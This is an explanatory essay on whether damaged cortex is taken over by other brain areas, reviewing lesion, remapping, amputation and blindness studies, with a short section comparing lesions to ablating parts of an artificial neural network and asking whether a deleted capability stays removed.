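# Cortical plasticity after brain damage, and whether a capability removed from an AI system stays removed

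## What counts as one part of the brain taking over from another

Cortical plasticity is the capacity of the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of nerve cells that forms the outside of the brain, to change with experience, injury or the loss of a sense. Ordinary learning depends on it. Doctors and researchers also use it to explain why behaviour returns after damage, as when a stroke patient regains the use of a hand or a child who has lost one half of the cortex learns to talk. A common explanation is that intact tissue has taken over the work of the tissue that died. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this happens, and much of the disagreement depends on what "taking over" would mean. A related question has come up in artificial intelligence, where engineers sometimes delete part of a trained system in the hope of removing a particular ability.

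The cortex has two halves, the left and right hemispheres, each of which mainly serves the opposite side of the body. In each hemisphere, an area at the back receives signals from the eyes and one at the side receives signals from the ears. Two neighbouring strips run down from the crown, one for touch and one for movement. Neuroscientists call these the primary areas. Much of the remaining cortex, called the association cortex, combines signals from several of them. What an area can do depends largely on where its inputs come from, where its outputs go and how the cells inside it connect.

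Many areas also have an orderly layout. In the touch strip, the spot for the thumb lies next to the spot for the index finger, and so on across the hand. A cortical map is the layout of an area by what each spot responds to or controls. To draw one for the hand, a researcher touches each finger in turn, records the response at every spot, and assigns each spot to the finger that produced the strongest response. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that this winner-takes-all procedure makes the borders look much sharper than they are. A spot marked "index finger" may also respond, more weakly, to the middle finger. So when a map changes after an injury, which researchers call remapping, there are at least two possible explanations. The spot may have acquired a new response, or the loss of the stronger response may have revealed a weak one that was already there,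 which is called unmasking.

### Broca's patients and Lashley's rats

Researchers first learned what different brain areas do by studying lesions, meaning damage to a limited region. If damage to one place eliminates one ability and leaves the others intact, something at that place was necessary for that ability.

In April 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital near Paris, took charge of a dying patient named Leborgne, who had lived there for twenty-one years without speaking. Leborgne answered any question with "tan", said twice, and a gesture of his left hand. His tongue moved freely, and he understood nearly everything that people said. When Broca asked how long he had been at the hospital, he correctly indicated twenty-one years by opening his hand four times and then holding up one finger. Broca reasoned that a faculty that can be lost alone must be distinct from those that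 remain. His colleague Auburtin held that speech depends on the frontal lobes, and had offered to give up the theory if a single clear case contradicted it. Auburtin examined Leborgne before the autopsy so that he could commit himself to a prediction. The autopsy supported his theory, revealing a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, at least three-quarters of it in the frontal lobe.

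By then the softening had spread widely, and Broca had to work out where it began. For the first ten years Leborgne had lost only speech; paralysis of the right arm and leg came later. The worst destruction was in the third frontal convolution, one of the ridges of the folded cortex. Broca inferred that the disease had probably started there and had affected only speech while it stayed in the frontal lobe. He thought it extremely probable that speech depends on the frontal lobe, but left it to further cases to decide which convolution was responsible. A second patient, Lelong, who had five words left, had damage in roughly the same spot, and the region is now called Broca's area.

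Both brains survive because Broca preserved them in alcohol and chose not to dissect them. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), scanned them and found more damage than anyone could have seen from outside. Leborgne had lost the entire insula, a patch of cortex hidden under the surface folds, and the full length of a fibre bundle that runs from the frontal lobe towards the back of the brain. Lelong's surface lesion reached only the rear part of what anatomists now call Broca's area, but he also had small lesions in the same bundle. Either man may therefore have lost speech partly because the damage cut a connection. A lesion shows that something at the damaged site was necessary for a function, but not that the site itself performed the function, since fibres passing through it may have joined two distant areas that performed it together.

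Other experimenters thought the search for single places was a mistake. The textbook account *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* (W. W. Norton) begins with Shepherd Ivory Franz, an American psychologist who taught cats to escape from a box and then removed parts of their cortex. Cats without frontal cortex lost the skill, but some relearned it quickly, and Franz concluded that other tissue must be able to do the same job. Karl Lashley, who learned the surgery from Franz, later tested large numbers of rats in mazes. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that the rats formed some habits more slowly the more cortex they had lost, and that the location of the loss made no difference.

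In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley report how closely the size of a rat's brain lesion correlated with the errors it made in learning a maze, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for three and 0.30 for one. The longest of these mazes was 6.5 times as hard as the shortest for intact rats and 20.6 times as hard for rats with lesions. Lashley used the term "mass action" for the rule that loss grows with the amount of tissue destroyed, and "equipotentiality" for the apparent capacity of any intact part to do what a destroyed part used to do.

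The evidence never showed that equipotentiality holds across the whole cortex, which would make takeover normal. In the same table of Lashley and Wiley, the size of a lesion in the visual area shows no relation to how well rats saw patterns, and almost none (0.08) to how fast they learned to tell light from dark. Even the maze results look less clear when re-examined. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, went back to Lashley's records of rats that had learned a maze before surgery and had to run it again afterwards. Among animals that had lost 11.6 to 14.9 per cent of the cortex, those with damage towards the back and top of the brain made significantly more errors than before, while those with little or no damage there did not. The second group contained only four rats, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove much. Lesion size also mattered to some extent,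 because very small lesions in the sensitive region did no harm.

Mass action can also be explained without assuming that cortical tissue is interchangeable. A rat in a maze uses sight, smell, touch and hearing together. According to W. W. Norton, some of Lashley's successors suggested that the maze habit consists of many local connections in many places, so a larger lesion removes more of them. Performance would then decline with the size of the damage even though each piece of cortex kept its own speciality. This explanation seems better, so a graded loss alone is poor evidence that one area can stand in for another.

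### How behaviour returns

Test scores seldom show why a patient has improved. Part of the early improvement usually does not involve one part of the brain taking over from another. Fresh damage makes the surrounding tissue swell and disturbs its blood supply. Distant areas that used to receive signals from the damaged area can also become less active for a while, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. As the swelling goes down and the distant areas recover, tissue that never died resumes its old function.

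Spared tissue of the same kind can also do more than it used to. A stroke rarely destroys every cell that serves the hand, and the surviving pathways to the spinal cord, though sparse, can strengthen with use. Sometimes the matching area in the other hemisphere, called the homologous area, takes on the extra work. Language is the usual example. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, but Makin and Krakauer point out that the matching areas on the right also respond to sentences in healthy adults. If language shifts to the right after damage on the left, those areas may only be doing more of what they already did.

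Some people and animals reach the goal in another way. Leborgne got most of his ideas across by gesture for years without recovering a single word. Lashley saw rats with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, roll through a maze along the correct path, so counting only correct arrivals would have shown no loss.

Tissue may also take on a function it did not serve before. Neuroscientists call this reorganisation, though reassignment is a plainer word. None of the cases described so far is an example of it, because in each one either surviving tissue kept doing its old kind of work or the lost function stayed lost.

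### Three tests for reassignment

Makin and Krakauer say that a brain area has reorganised only if it meets three conditions. It must respond to a new input or, if it is in the motor cortex, produce a new output. It must perform a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain. And the rest of the brain must use the result in a way that affects behaviour.

An invented case shows that one of these conditions can be met without the others. Suppose that a patch of touch cortex loses its input from the thumb, and fibres carrying signals from the ear grow into it. The patch now responds to clicks, which it does in no healthy brain, so the input is new. But it performs no new computation, because it treats clicks exactly as it used to treat taps: it registers that something happened and how strongly, and cannot tell a high click from a low one. A surgeon then cools the patch until its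 cells stop firing, and the patient hears just as well as before, because no other area was using the signal. A scan of this patient would appear to show hearing "invading" the territory of touch, but no part of the brain would have taken over from another.

Many researchers use "reorganisation" more loosely. The review *Hallmarks of Brain Plasticity* gives the standard account. It describes the cortex next to a deprived region expanding within minutes of the injury, attributes this to the unmasking of latent connections, and calls it acute reorganisation. Under the stricter tests, unmasking does not qualify. Makin and Krakauer reviewed the best-known studies, ten of them by the count of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Makin works, and concluded that none passes all three tests. Others think the cortex is more flexible, and some hold that at birth it can take on almost any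 cognitive function. A later review, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, treats what should count as reorganisation as an open question.

Makin and Krakauer argue that how the brain recovers a function such as speech matters because it changes what a therapist should attempt. If cortex can acquire new functions, therapy should try to bring that about; if it cannot, therapy should train and stimulate the pathways that survived.

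### Active tissue and necessary tissue

Most claims of takeover in people rest on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. A scan can show that an area becomes more active during a task, but not that the task depends on that area. Many areas receive signals they don't use, and an area that has lost its main input may respond more strongly to its remaining input, either because inhibition is reduced or because its cells adjust to keep their overall activity steady. Makin and Krakauer note that either process can raise activity substantially without changing the information the rest of the brain gets from the area.

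Finer analysis helps only partly. A researcher can test whether an area's detailed pattern of activity, rather than its average, differs between, say, two sounds. If it does, the area carries information about the sounds. But even if a computer can detect that difference in the data, the brain may not use it.

Testing whether tissue is necessary requires disturbing it. In healthy volunteers and patients, researchers usually do this with transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the cortex below and momentarily disrupts its activity. If errors increase when the coil is over the tissue but not when it is elsewhere, the tissue was probably contributing. This is not conclusive, because the effects of repeated pulses travel along connections to other areas, and the area under the coil may not be the one that matters.

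A second lesion gives a firmer answer, though researchers can make one only in animals. Makin and Krakauer emphasise an experiment by Liu and Rouiller on two monkeys that had lost the entire hand region of the primary motor cortex and had regained much of their hand use after about four months. On the takeover account, neighbouring motor cortex had become a new hand region. At nine months the experimenters silenced that neighbouring cortex with a drug, and the monkeys' hands worked as well as before. The old deficit came back only when they disabled the premotor cortex, an area in front that had its own hand regions before the injury. Two monkeys is a small sample, but the experiment identified the tissue behind the recovery, which a scan would not have done, and showed that this tissue already served the hand.

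The best candidate for true reassignment comes from experiments on ferrets. Experimenters diverted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the relay station that feeds the auditory cortex. When the animals were grown, their auditory cortex contained patches tuned to lines of particular orientations, much as visual cortex does. The ferrets could tell a light from a sound while relying mainly on the diverted route. When the experimenters destroyed the auditory cortex, detection of the light collapsed but detection of the sound did not, so behaviour depended on the new input. Makin and Krakauer still do not conclude that the auditory cortex was reassigned, because noticing a light only requires detecting a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway, and nobody had shown that the ferrets used the orientation patches for anything.

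Their caution is reasonable, but it reveals a weakness in the test for a new computation. Almost any two functions look alike under a general enough description, and "detecting a signal" is very general. In some cases, how specifically we describe what an area does will decide whether its computation counts as new before anyone runs an experiment.

### Deleting part of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The weights determine what the network does. A training procedure sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a network trained in this way to predict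 the next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model, usually on much less data.

No programmer decides where in the weights a skill will end up, so an engineer who wants to find it is in roughly the position Broca was in in 1861. The closest equivalent to a lesion is ablation, a term taken from the animal experiments. An engineer disables a chosen part of the network, usually by setting its weights or outputs to zero, and observes what the network can no longer do. This is far better controlled than anything possible in a hospital, because nothing swells, the rest of the network is unchanged, and the engineer can undo the damage or repeat it on identical copies. But the reasoning has the same limits as in brain research. A unit can be active during a task without contributing to it, and a part whose loss ruins a skill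 may only have carried signals between the parts that performed it.

Some networks are built from separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training and, despite the name, need not follow subjects that a person would recognise, such as chemistry or French.

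Suppose a developer wants to release a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, so it finds the part that seems to hold the relevant knowledge and deletes it. The model then fails every question on the subject. It may have lost the knowledge and have to learn it again from scratch. But other parts of the model may still hold enough to answer the questions in a different form, or fine-tuning may restore the old performance with a fraction of the original training. Leborgne's silence did not mean that he had no answer to give, and a model's failure right after the deletion may not mean that the knowledge is gone. This matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep training them.

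## How body maps change when a finger, nerve or limb is lost

The belief that intact tissue can take over idle cortex in an adult comes mainly from experiments on monkeys' hands. In the early 1980s Michael Merzenich, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues cut nerves or removed fingers in adult monkeys. They then mapped the touch strip to see what had happened to the part that had lost its input. Studies of development had suggested that nerve endings hardly move after early life, so it was reasonable to expect a permanent gap in the map.

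In *Somatosensory Cortical Map Changes Following Digit Amputation in Adult Monkeys*, Merzenich, Nelson and colleagues (1984) lowered a fine electrode into the cortex of anaesthetised owl monkeys at 244 to 342 places per map. At each place they touched the hand with a thin glass probe, just hard enough to dent the skin visibly, and noted which patch of skin made the cells fire (the cells' receptive field). They then drew a border around all the places whose receptive fields lay on the same finger.

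### What came at once and what took months

The group had begun with the median nerve, which serves the palm side of the thumb, the index finger and most of the middle finger. They cut the nerve and tied it off so it could not regrow. According to *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983), the nerve's entire former territory in the cortex responded to the surrounding skin two to nine months later. Much of it responded to the back of the thumb and index finger, although the group had found no such responses there in normal animals.

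As soon as the nerve was dead, cells that had responded to the palm side of a finger began responding to the back of the same finger. The new map was crude and had gaps, and its large receptive fields overlapped haphazardly. Over the following weeks and months, the map became complete and orderly, and the receptive fields shrank. The area that had served the palm responded to nothing at first, then came to respond to neighbouring skin over a number of days.

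Fibres cannot grow to new targets in minutes, so input from the back of the finger must already have been reaching these cells, but too weakly to make them fire while input from the palm side dominated. This is the original case of unmasking, which researchers usually attribute to reduced inhibition. The slower refinement of the map probably depends on ordinary learning, in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger.

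Removing a finger is a harsher test because it also eliminates input from the back of the finger. Merzenich and colleagues mapped one monkey before and 62 days after amputating its middle finger. By then, all 42 recording sites in the finger's old territory responded to neighbouring skin. The index finger's area had grown from 1.02 to 1.84 square millimetres and the ring finger's from 0.99 to 1.63, while the areas for the thumb and little finger had hardly changed.

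The expansion reached only 500 to 700 micrometres past the old border. Most of the monkeys with amputations had a patch in the middle that responded to no touch at all. In one animal that had lost two fingers, the patch had shrunk somewhat but was still there after eight and a half months. Merzenich and colleagues took this limit as evidence that the cortex selects among inputs it already has, so a neighbouring area can expand only as far as its existing branches extend. A single incoming fibre branches across 150 to 450 micrometres of this cortex, and fibres also spread out at the relay stations below it, so each spot receives signals from much more skin than it normally responds to. The researchers could not rule out the growth of new fibres, but they could explain their results without it.

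They also suggested that a finger with more cortex might have a finer sense of touch, citing old reports that touch sharpens on the stumps of amputated limbs. But Makin and Krakauer note in *Against cortical reorganisation* that people who have lost a finger are no better at feeling light touches or fine detail with the neighbouring fingers, and that other researchers have since challenged the reports about stumps. Nobody has shown that any of the monkeys' behaviour depended on the changes in their maps.

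### The face in the hand area

In 1991 Pons and colleagues described a far larger shift in monkeys that had lost all feeling from one arm. The hand area now responded to touch on the chin and lower face, mapped in the same order as on the skin. The face area lies next to the hand area, but very few fibres cross between them, so unmasking inside the cortex seemed an unlikely cause. Researchers proposed that new fibres had sprouted across the boundary. If so, the hand area had gained an input that no normal hand area has, which would meet the first of Makin and Krakauer's three conditions for reassignment.

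Signals from the hand and the face reach the cortex by separate routes through the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The hand's signals pass through the cuneate nucleus, and the face's arrive by the trigeminal nerve. In 2014 Kambi and colleagues silenced the possible sources of the hand area's responses to the face. The responses persisted when they silenced the cortical face area but disappeared when they silenced the cuneate nucleus. Signals from the face were therefore entering the hand's pathway in the brainstem and reaching the hand area by its usual route. Another group found no increase in fibres crossing the cortical boundary between the hand and face areas.

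Makin and Krakauer conclude that there is no need to assume that the cortex reorganised at all. That seems right about the cortex, but a previously ineffective connection between face and hand pathways did become effective somewhere in the brainstem. The responses it produced in the hand area were much weaker than those in the face area.

### How a map can change when no response does

A cortical map drawn by the winner-takes-all method can change for a reason unrelated to the brain. The invented figures below give the strength of response, from 0 to 10, at four neighbouring spots.

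| Spot | Index finger | Middle finger | Ring finger | Winner among all three | Winner without the middle finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 | Index | Index |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3 | Middle | Index |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 | Middle | Ring |
| D | 1 | 4 | 9 | Ring | Ring |

When the experimenter compares all three fingers, the middle finger has the highest response at spots B and C, so the map assigns both spots to it. After amputating that finger, the experimenter can no longer touch it, so its column is removed and each spot goes to the finger with the highest remaining number. The index finger gains B and the ring finger gains C, which doubles the territory of each. On a coloured map, the two fingers seem to have spread into the middle finger's area, but the remaining numbers haven't changed. To show that the index finger's response at B had really increased, the experimenter would have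 to measure a value above 5 there.

This can't be the whole explanation for the monkeys. When Merzenich's group mapped normal animals, they touched every finger with a light probe and rarely found a site that responded to the palm side of more than one finger. The index finger's score at a spot like B would usually have been close to 0, so something had to change before the cells there would respond to it. The new receptive fields also kept shrinking for months, which no choice of method would produce. Makin and Krakauer accept that some remapping is real. They think the sudden, all-or-nothing jump of a border may be artificial, and they attribute the rest to the strengthening of connections that already existed.

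### Numbing one finger

A local anaesthetic can numb a person's finger while leaving it in place to be touched. In *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022) injected an anaesthetic into the right index finger of healthy volunteers and scanned their brains while stimulating each finger in turn. They also scanned the volunteers in a separate session without the injection. The block worked, because when volunteers judged the direction of fine grooves with the numbed finger, their score fell from 98 per cent to 53, no better than guessing. The middle finger next to it was unaffected.

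The researchers first left the index finger out of their analysis of the scans taken after the injection, as if it had been lost. Its neighbours appeared to take over its territory, as in the monkeys. But the same apparent takeover showed up in the scans without the injection when the researchers left the index finger out of those too. When they excluded the finger from both sessions, the block made no significant difference to the neighbours' share. Including it in both left a small shift towards the neighbours that fell just short of statistical significance. The thumb and middle finger did not produce stronger responses in the index finger's territory than before.

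The block did, however, make the other fingers' territories less selective for their own fingers, by about 22 per cent on average, and fingers far from the numb one were affected as much as its neighbours. Some trace of the index finger also persisted outside its own territory. Removing the finger's input from a computer model did not reproduce this pattern. Wesselink and colleagues also had to lower the responsiveness of the whole hand area by about a quarter and raise it selectively for the index finger. So the adult cortex adjusted within hours, apparently in a way that kept its overall activity steady and preserved what was left of the numb finger's representation. The experiment was too short to show what happens over months.

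### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

Most studies of amputees have no brain scans from before the operation, so they compare amputees with other people or one side of the brain with the other. Their results conflict. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* found that amputees' lip area lay on average 7.8 millimetres closer to the hand area on the affected side of the brain than on the other side. *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* found shifted lip responses in people born without a hand but no significant shift in people who had lost one later, although some of its tests on the second group were inconclusive.

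In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) followed the same people through the loss of an arm. Over seven years they approached 18 people preparing for an amputation, and three completed the study. They scanned each of the three twice before the operation, then three and six months after it. One returned for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. They also scanned 16 people with both arms over a similar six-month period, to measure how much these maps vary without an amputation.

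In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, the missing hand they could still feel. Trying to move differs from imagining a movement. The attempts made muscles in the stump contract, and the touch and movement areas responded to the attempts but not to imagined movement.

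The maps barely changed. The centre of each finger's activity moved no more than it did in the controls over six months. The detailed pattern for each phantom finger closely resembled that for the real one, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. The researchers also trained a program to tell the fingers apart in scans from before the amputation, then tested it on the last scans taken afterwards. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two participants and 67 per cent for the third, who returned after five years. All three scores were well above chance. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area. Another 26 people, who had lost a hand or arm on average more than 23 years earlier, had similar maps.

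The map of the hand may have lost a little detail, since in two of the three participants the fingers were less distinct at the last scan than before the operation. Schone and colleagues suggest this may only reflect the long gap between scans. A study of three people can't rule out small changes, or large ones in some other people, but it does show that losing an arm doesn't always lead to a takeover of the hand area.

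Askham (2025), in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, reports two objections from Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University who is not convinced that the question is settled. First, the monkey maps came from touch, whereas trying to move a missing finger sends signals into the touch strip from the brain's own movement areas, so a change in the touch map could have gone unnoticed. Second, the participants had diseased or injured arms, so they may have lost some sensation, and their maps may have shifted, before the first scan.

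In reply to the first objection, Makin, who led the study, said that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so a takeover by the face should have been visible, but it was not. This is a good answer for the face but does not cover the skin of the stump, which the researchers did not map by touch. In Merzenich's monkeys, the cortical territory of a finger's stump sometimes expanded ten- to fifteenfold.

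The second objection is stronger for some participants than for others. One had lived with a slow-growing tumour for decades, and repeated surgery had left the fingers stiff and their activity harder to tell apart. Another had a fast-growing malformation of the blood vessels and still had good control of the hand. Both kept their maps. It would also be odd if a partial loss of sensation had completed the remapping and the later total loss had added nothing.

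Newer evidence shows that touch maps in adults can change after an injury, though perhaps not because the cortex itself has changed. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) vibrated the fingertips of 30 uninjured people and 21 patients who had had a hand nerve cut and repaired. The patients' finger maps were distorted, most clearly around the middle finger. A repaired nerve regrows without guidance, so a fibre that used to serve one finger may end up in another. Weber and colleagues think this misrouting probably caused the distortion and that the circuits in the cortex may be largely intact. But misrouting does not explain all their results. The touch strip also responded more strongly than normal to the repaired hand, which suggests weaker inhibition in the cortex. The map of the uninjured hand was somewhat unusual too,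 possibly because the patients had changed how they used it. The researchers found no reliable link between how abnormal a patient's map was and how well the hand worked.

### What phantom hands add

Merzenich and colleagues noted in 1984 that phantom sensations are hard to explain if neighbouring fingers take over a missing finger's territory in the touch strip. If the strip contributes to the feeling of the missing finger, that feeling must come from cells that now serve its neighbours. Yet people who have lost a finger do not confuse a touch on the next finger with a touch on the missing one. The group suggested that the same cells could signal different places on the skin at different times. The sensations are easier to explain if the territory never stopped representing the missing finger, and Makin and Krakauer cite a man whose phantom fingers still produced an orderly map more than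 thirty years after he lost his hand.

Phantom sensations no longer seem to support the opposite view, that the face takes over the hand area after an amputation. They seemed to in the early 1990s, when the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described amputees who felt a touch on the missing hand when he touched their face. But he had asked them directly about sensations in the phantom, and people may report what a question leads them to expect. Later experimenters also touched other parts of the body, asked about the intact hand, and tested people who had never lost a limb. In those experiments, amputees reported such sensations no more often in the phantom than in the intact hand, and no more often than people who had never lost a limb.

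Electrically stimulating a patch of cortex tests how the rest of the brain interprets activity there. Flesher and colleagues implanted electrodes in the hand area of a patient whose limbs were paralysed and whose hand had lost feeling. Small currents produced sensations only in that hand. If the rest of the brain had come to interpret activity in this area as touch on the face, the patient should have felt something on the face. This was a single patient with a spinal injury rather than an amputation, but stimulating the cut nerves in an amputee's stump also produces feeling in the missing hand.

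The dispute matters for treating the phantom limb pain that many amputees have. Some treatments try to reverse the cortical takeover that is supposed to cause this pain. Schone told Askham that this is futile if there was no takeover, and that treating the severed nerves may work better.

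## What the visual cortex does in people born blind

Adults who lose an arm have already formed a map of the hand, and most of that map seems to survive. Blindness from birth is a better test of whether cortex can take on a new function, because the visual cortex never receives its usual input. The visual cortex is also far larger than the hand area. Xiao and colleagues note in their 2026 review, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, that more than a third of the cortex in primates is associated with vision.

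The visual cortex occupies the occipital lobe, at the back of the head. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, which detects simple features such as the angle of an edge. V1 sends signals to a series of higher visual areas further forward, some of which respond mainly to motion, faces or bodies. In people born blind, much of the visual cortex becomes active when they feel shapes, listen or follow speech. Researchers call this a cross-modal response, meaning that one sense, or language, activates an area that normally serves another sense. They disagree about whether the tissue has acquired a new function or is performing its usual one on a different input.

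### Braille, verbs and sentences

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues measured blood flow in the brains of Braille readers who had gone blind early in life. When they made judgements by touch, V1 and neighbouring areas became more active, whereas in sighted people these areas became less active. Touch that required no judgement had no effect on the visual areas of either group. The response does not seem to come from years of practice with Braille, because higher visual areas also responded to touch in people who had lost their sight late and never learned Braille (Sadato, 2005, *How the Blind "See" Braille*).

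To test whether readers need this activity, Cohen and colleagues (1997) delivered magnetic pulses over the back of the head while people read by touch. Blind readers made about twice as many errors as when the coil fired into the air. The pulses did not disturb touch in sighted people. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer object that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch strip. They argue that if the visual cortex had taken over some of the work of touch, it should not matter more than the touch strip itself. This is a fair argument against the idea that V1 has become a touch area, but reading also involves recognising words, and V1 might contribute to that.

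In 2004 Amedi and colleagues used a task that involved no touch. Nine people who had been blind since early childhood and nine sighted people heard a noun and answered with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". The pulses began after the noun ended, so they could not interfere with hearing it. Pulses over the left V1 raised the blind group's average error rate to about 16 per cent, from 10 per cent with a sham coil. The sighted group's rate went from 10 to 11 per cent, but pulses over the left frontal cortex raised it to 23 per cent. The blind group's most common errors were in meaning, such as "jump" for "apple". Participants said they had trouble finding the right word, not pronouncing it.

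Amedi's group acknowledged that the pulses might have disrupted communication between the visual cortex and the frontal language areas. However, a case of brain damage also suggests that people born blind use the visual cortex for language. A skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, suddenly became unable to read it after damage to both occipital lobes. As in Leborgne's case, the damage may also have cut fibres that only passed through the area.

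Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex can make sighted people see flashes of light. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) reported that some blind Braille readers instead felt touches on their fingers, and that the fingers corresponded in an orderly way to the places stimulated. Activity starting in the visual cortex could therefore lead to a feeling of touch, but it is unclear whether the visual cortex produced the feeling or passed the signal on to the touch strip.

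In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011), the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues compared brain responses to sentences and to degraded speech. Sentences produced more activity in the left visual cortex of people born blind, even though the tasks with degraded speech were harder. The activity also depended on the sounds of the language, the meanings of words and how words combined into sentences. Other groups have since found that the activity increases with grammatical complexity, and that blind people with stronger activity do better on tests of grammar. Similar studies report responses to spoken arithmetic that increase as the problems get harder.

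### Two accounts of the same activity

Bedny (2017), in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, concludes that cortical areas are, at birth, "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions". The word "pluripotent" usually describes a stem cell that can become almost any type of tissue. On this account, an area specialises according to the information it receives while the brain develops. The visual cortex receives long connections from frontal and parietal areas that deal with language, number and planning. Signals from the eyes normally dominate this input. In people born blind, input from the other areas shapes the developing tissue, which comes to do similar work. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) restated this position in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. The position still allows for limits on how an area can specialise, because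 the connections an infant is born with restrict what information reaches it.

The rival account holds that an area keeps its computation and changes only its input. An area that tracks moving objects by sight in sighted people would track them by sound or touch in blind people. This input-independent account has good support in the higher visual areas. In blind people, the motion area (MT or V5) responds to moving sounds and to movement across the skin. Another area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people. When blind and sighted people felt moulds of hands and of lifeless objects, this area responded more strongly to the hands in both groups.

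Mattioni and colleagues (2020) played the sounds of different categories of natural objects to people blind from an early age, and presented the same categories to sighted people as both pictures and sounds. They then tested how well a program could distinguish each pair of categories using activity in a stretch of higher visual cortex. The results showed which categories produced similar activity. The pattern of similarities for sounds in the blind group resembled the pattern for pictures in the sighted group. The program could also distinguish the sounds using activity in sighted people's visual cortex, but less well. Makin and Krakauer infer that blindness strengthens a response that everyone has.

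Two areas can sort objects in similar ways for different reasons, though. Xiao and colleagues give the example of the visual word form area, which responds to written words in sighted people and to Braille in blind people. In sighted people the area processes the visual form of words, but in blind people it may process their sounds or meanings, which would be a different computation in the same location. The area could also be doing one computation on two kinds of input, since sighted people can develop the response to Braille too. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, 29 sighted adults used this area when reading with their fingers after a nine-month Braille course.

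Makin and Krakauer rely most on evidence from children who gain sight. Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see almost nothing, and surgeons have removed these from patients as old as twelve. If touch and language had taken over the visual cortex, new signals from the eyes should be of little use. Yet the children could take in some visual information immediately after surgery. They even experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars look unequal because they lie across converging lines. Some light may have reached their eyes before surgery and kept the circuits working. Makin and Krakauer reply that visual circuits in fish develop without any such activity, but fish have no cerebral cortex, so this support is indirect. The children's recovery does show that V1 kept its capacity for vision, but V1 might also have served another purpose before the surgery.

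The basic layout of the visual cortex also survives without sight. In sighted people, V1 and its neighbours each contain a map of the visual field, and spots that serve the same part of the field tend to be active together even at rest. Researchers have found the same arrangement in people born without eyes.

A narrower form of deprivation gives a similar result. In people with achromatopsia, the eye's cones, which serve colour and fine detail, have never worked. The centre of the retina contains only cones, so the patch of V1 that serves the centre of gaze has had no input since birth. In *Hierarchical cortical plasticity in congenital sight impairment*, researchers used lights that stimulate only the rods, the remaining receptors. Signals from the surrounding retina had not spread into the patch. These patients' eyes move involuntarily, which could hide a weak response, but those with steadier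 eyes showed no more activity there. However, V3, a later visual area, drew on smaller regions of V1 than usual. The researchers think this compensates for a coarser signal from V1. One reviewer objected that V3 cannot restore detail that V1 has lost, and that the study did not test whether the change improved the patients' sight.

### Language and general problem solving

Language is the hardest case for the input-independent account to explain. Hearing a moving car and seeing one both involve tracking motion, but nothing V1 does for sight obviously resembles working out the grammar of a sentence. Makin and Krakauer reply that nobody has decisively shown high-level thinking in V1, because the tasks being compared differ in too many ways. For example, a grammatically difficult sentence also demands more attention and memory than an easy one.

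Duymuş, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, took up that possibility directly. Certain frontal and parietal regions, which together form the multiple-demand network, become more active when almost any task gets harder. The researchers asked whether the visual cortex of blind people behaves in the same way. They tested 22 blind people, 16 of whom had been blind from birth, on up to four tasks that had easy and hard versions:

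- deciding by touch which of two raised shapes was larger
- remembering whether a letter matched the one heard one place earlier or three places earlier
- judging which of two tones lasted longer
- pressing the right button for a spoken number within 1.5 seconds or within half a second

In the blind participants, nearly the whole visual cortex on both sides became more active in the hard versions of all four tasks. Within each person, the spots that responded most strongly to one kind of difficulty also responded to the other three. Twenty blindfolded sighted people did the touch and memory tasks, and most of their visual cortex showed no such response. In the blind group, the auditory cortex did not respond to difficulty even in tasks that participants did by ear, so the visual cortex was not behaving like an extra hearing area.

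Duymuş and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex joins the multiple-demand network. They point out that the rest of the network responded less to difficulty in blind people than in sighted people, as if the visual cortex were doing some of the work. Another explanation is that blind people found the hard tasks easier because they have more practice in judging things by touch and remembering what they hear. The scans also don't show whether the activity helps with the tasks. The frontal regions might send a general signal that increases activity in the visual cortex during hard tasks, even if that activity does nothing useful.

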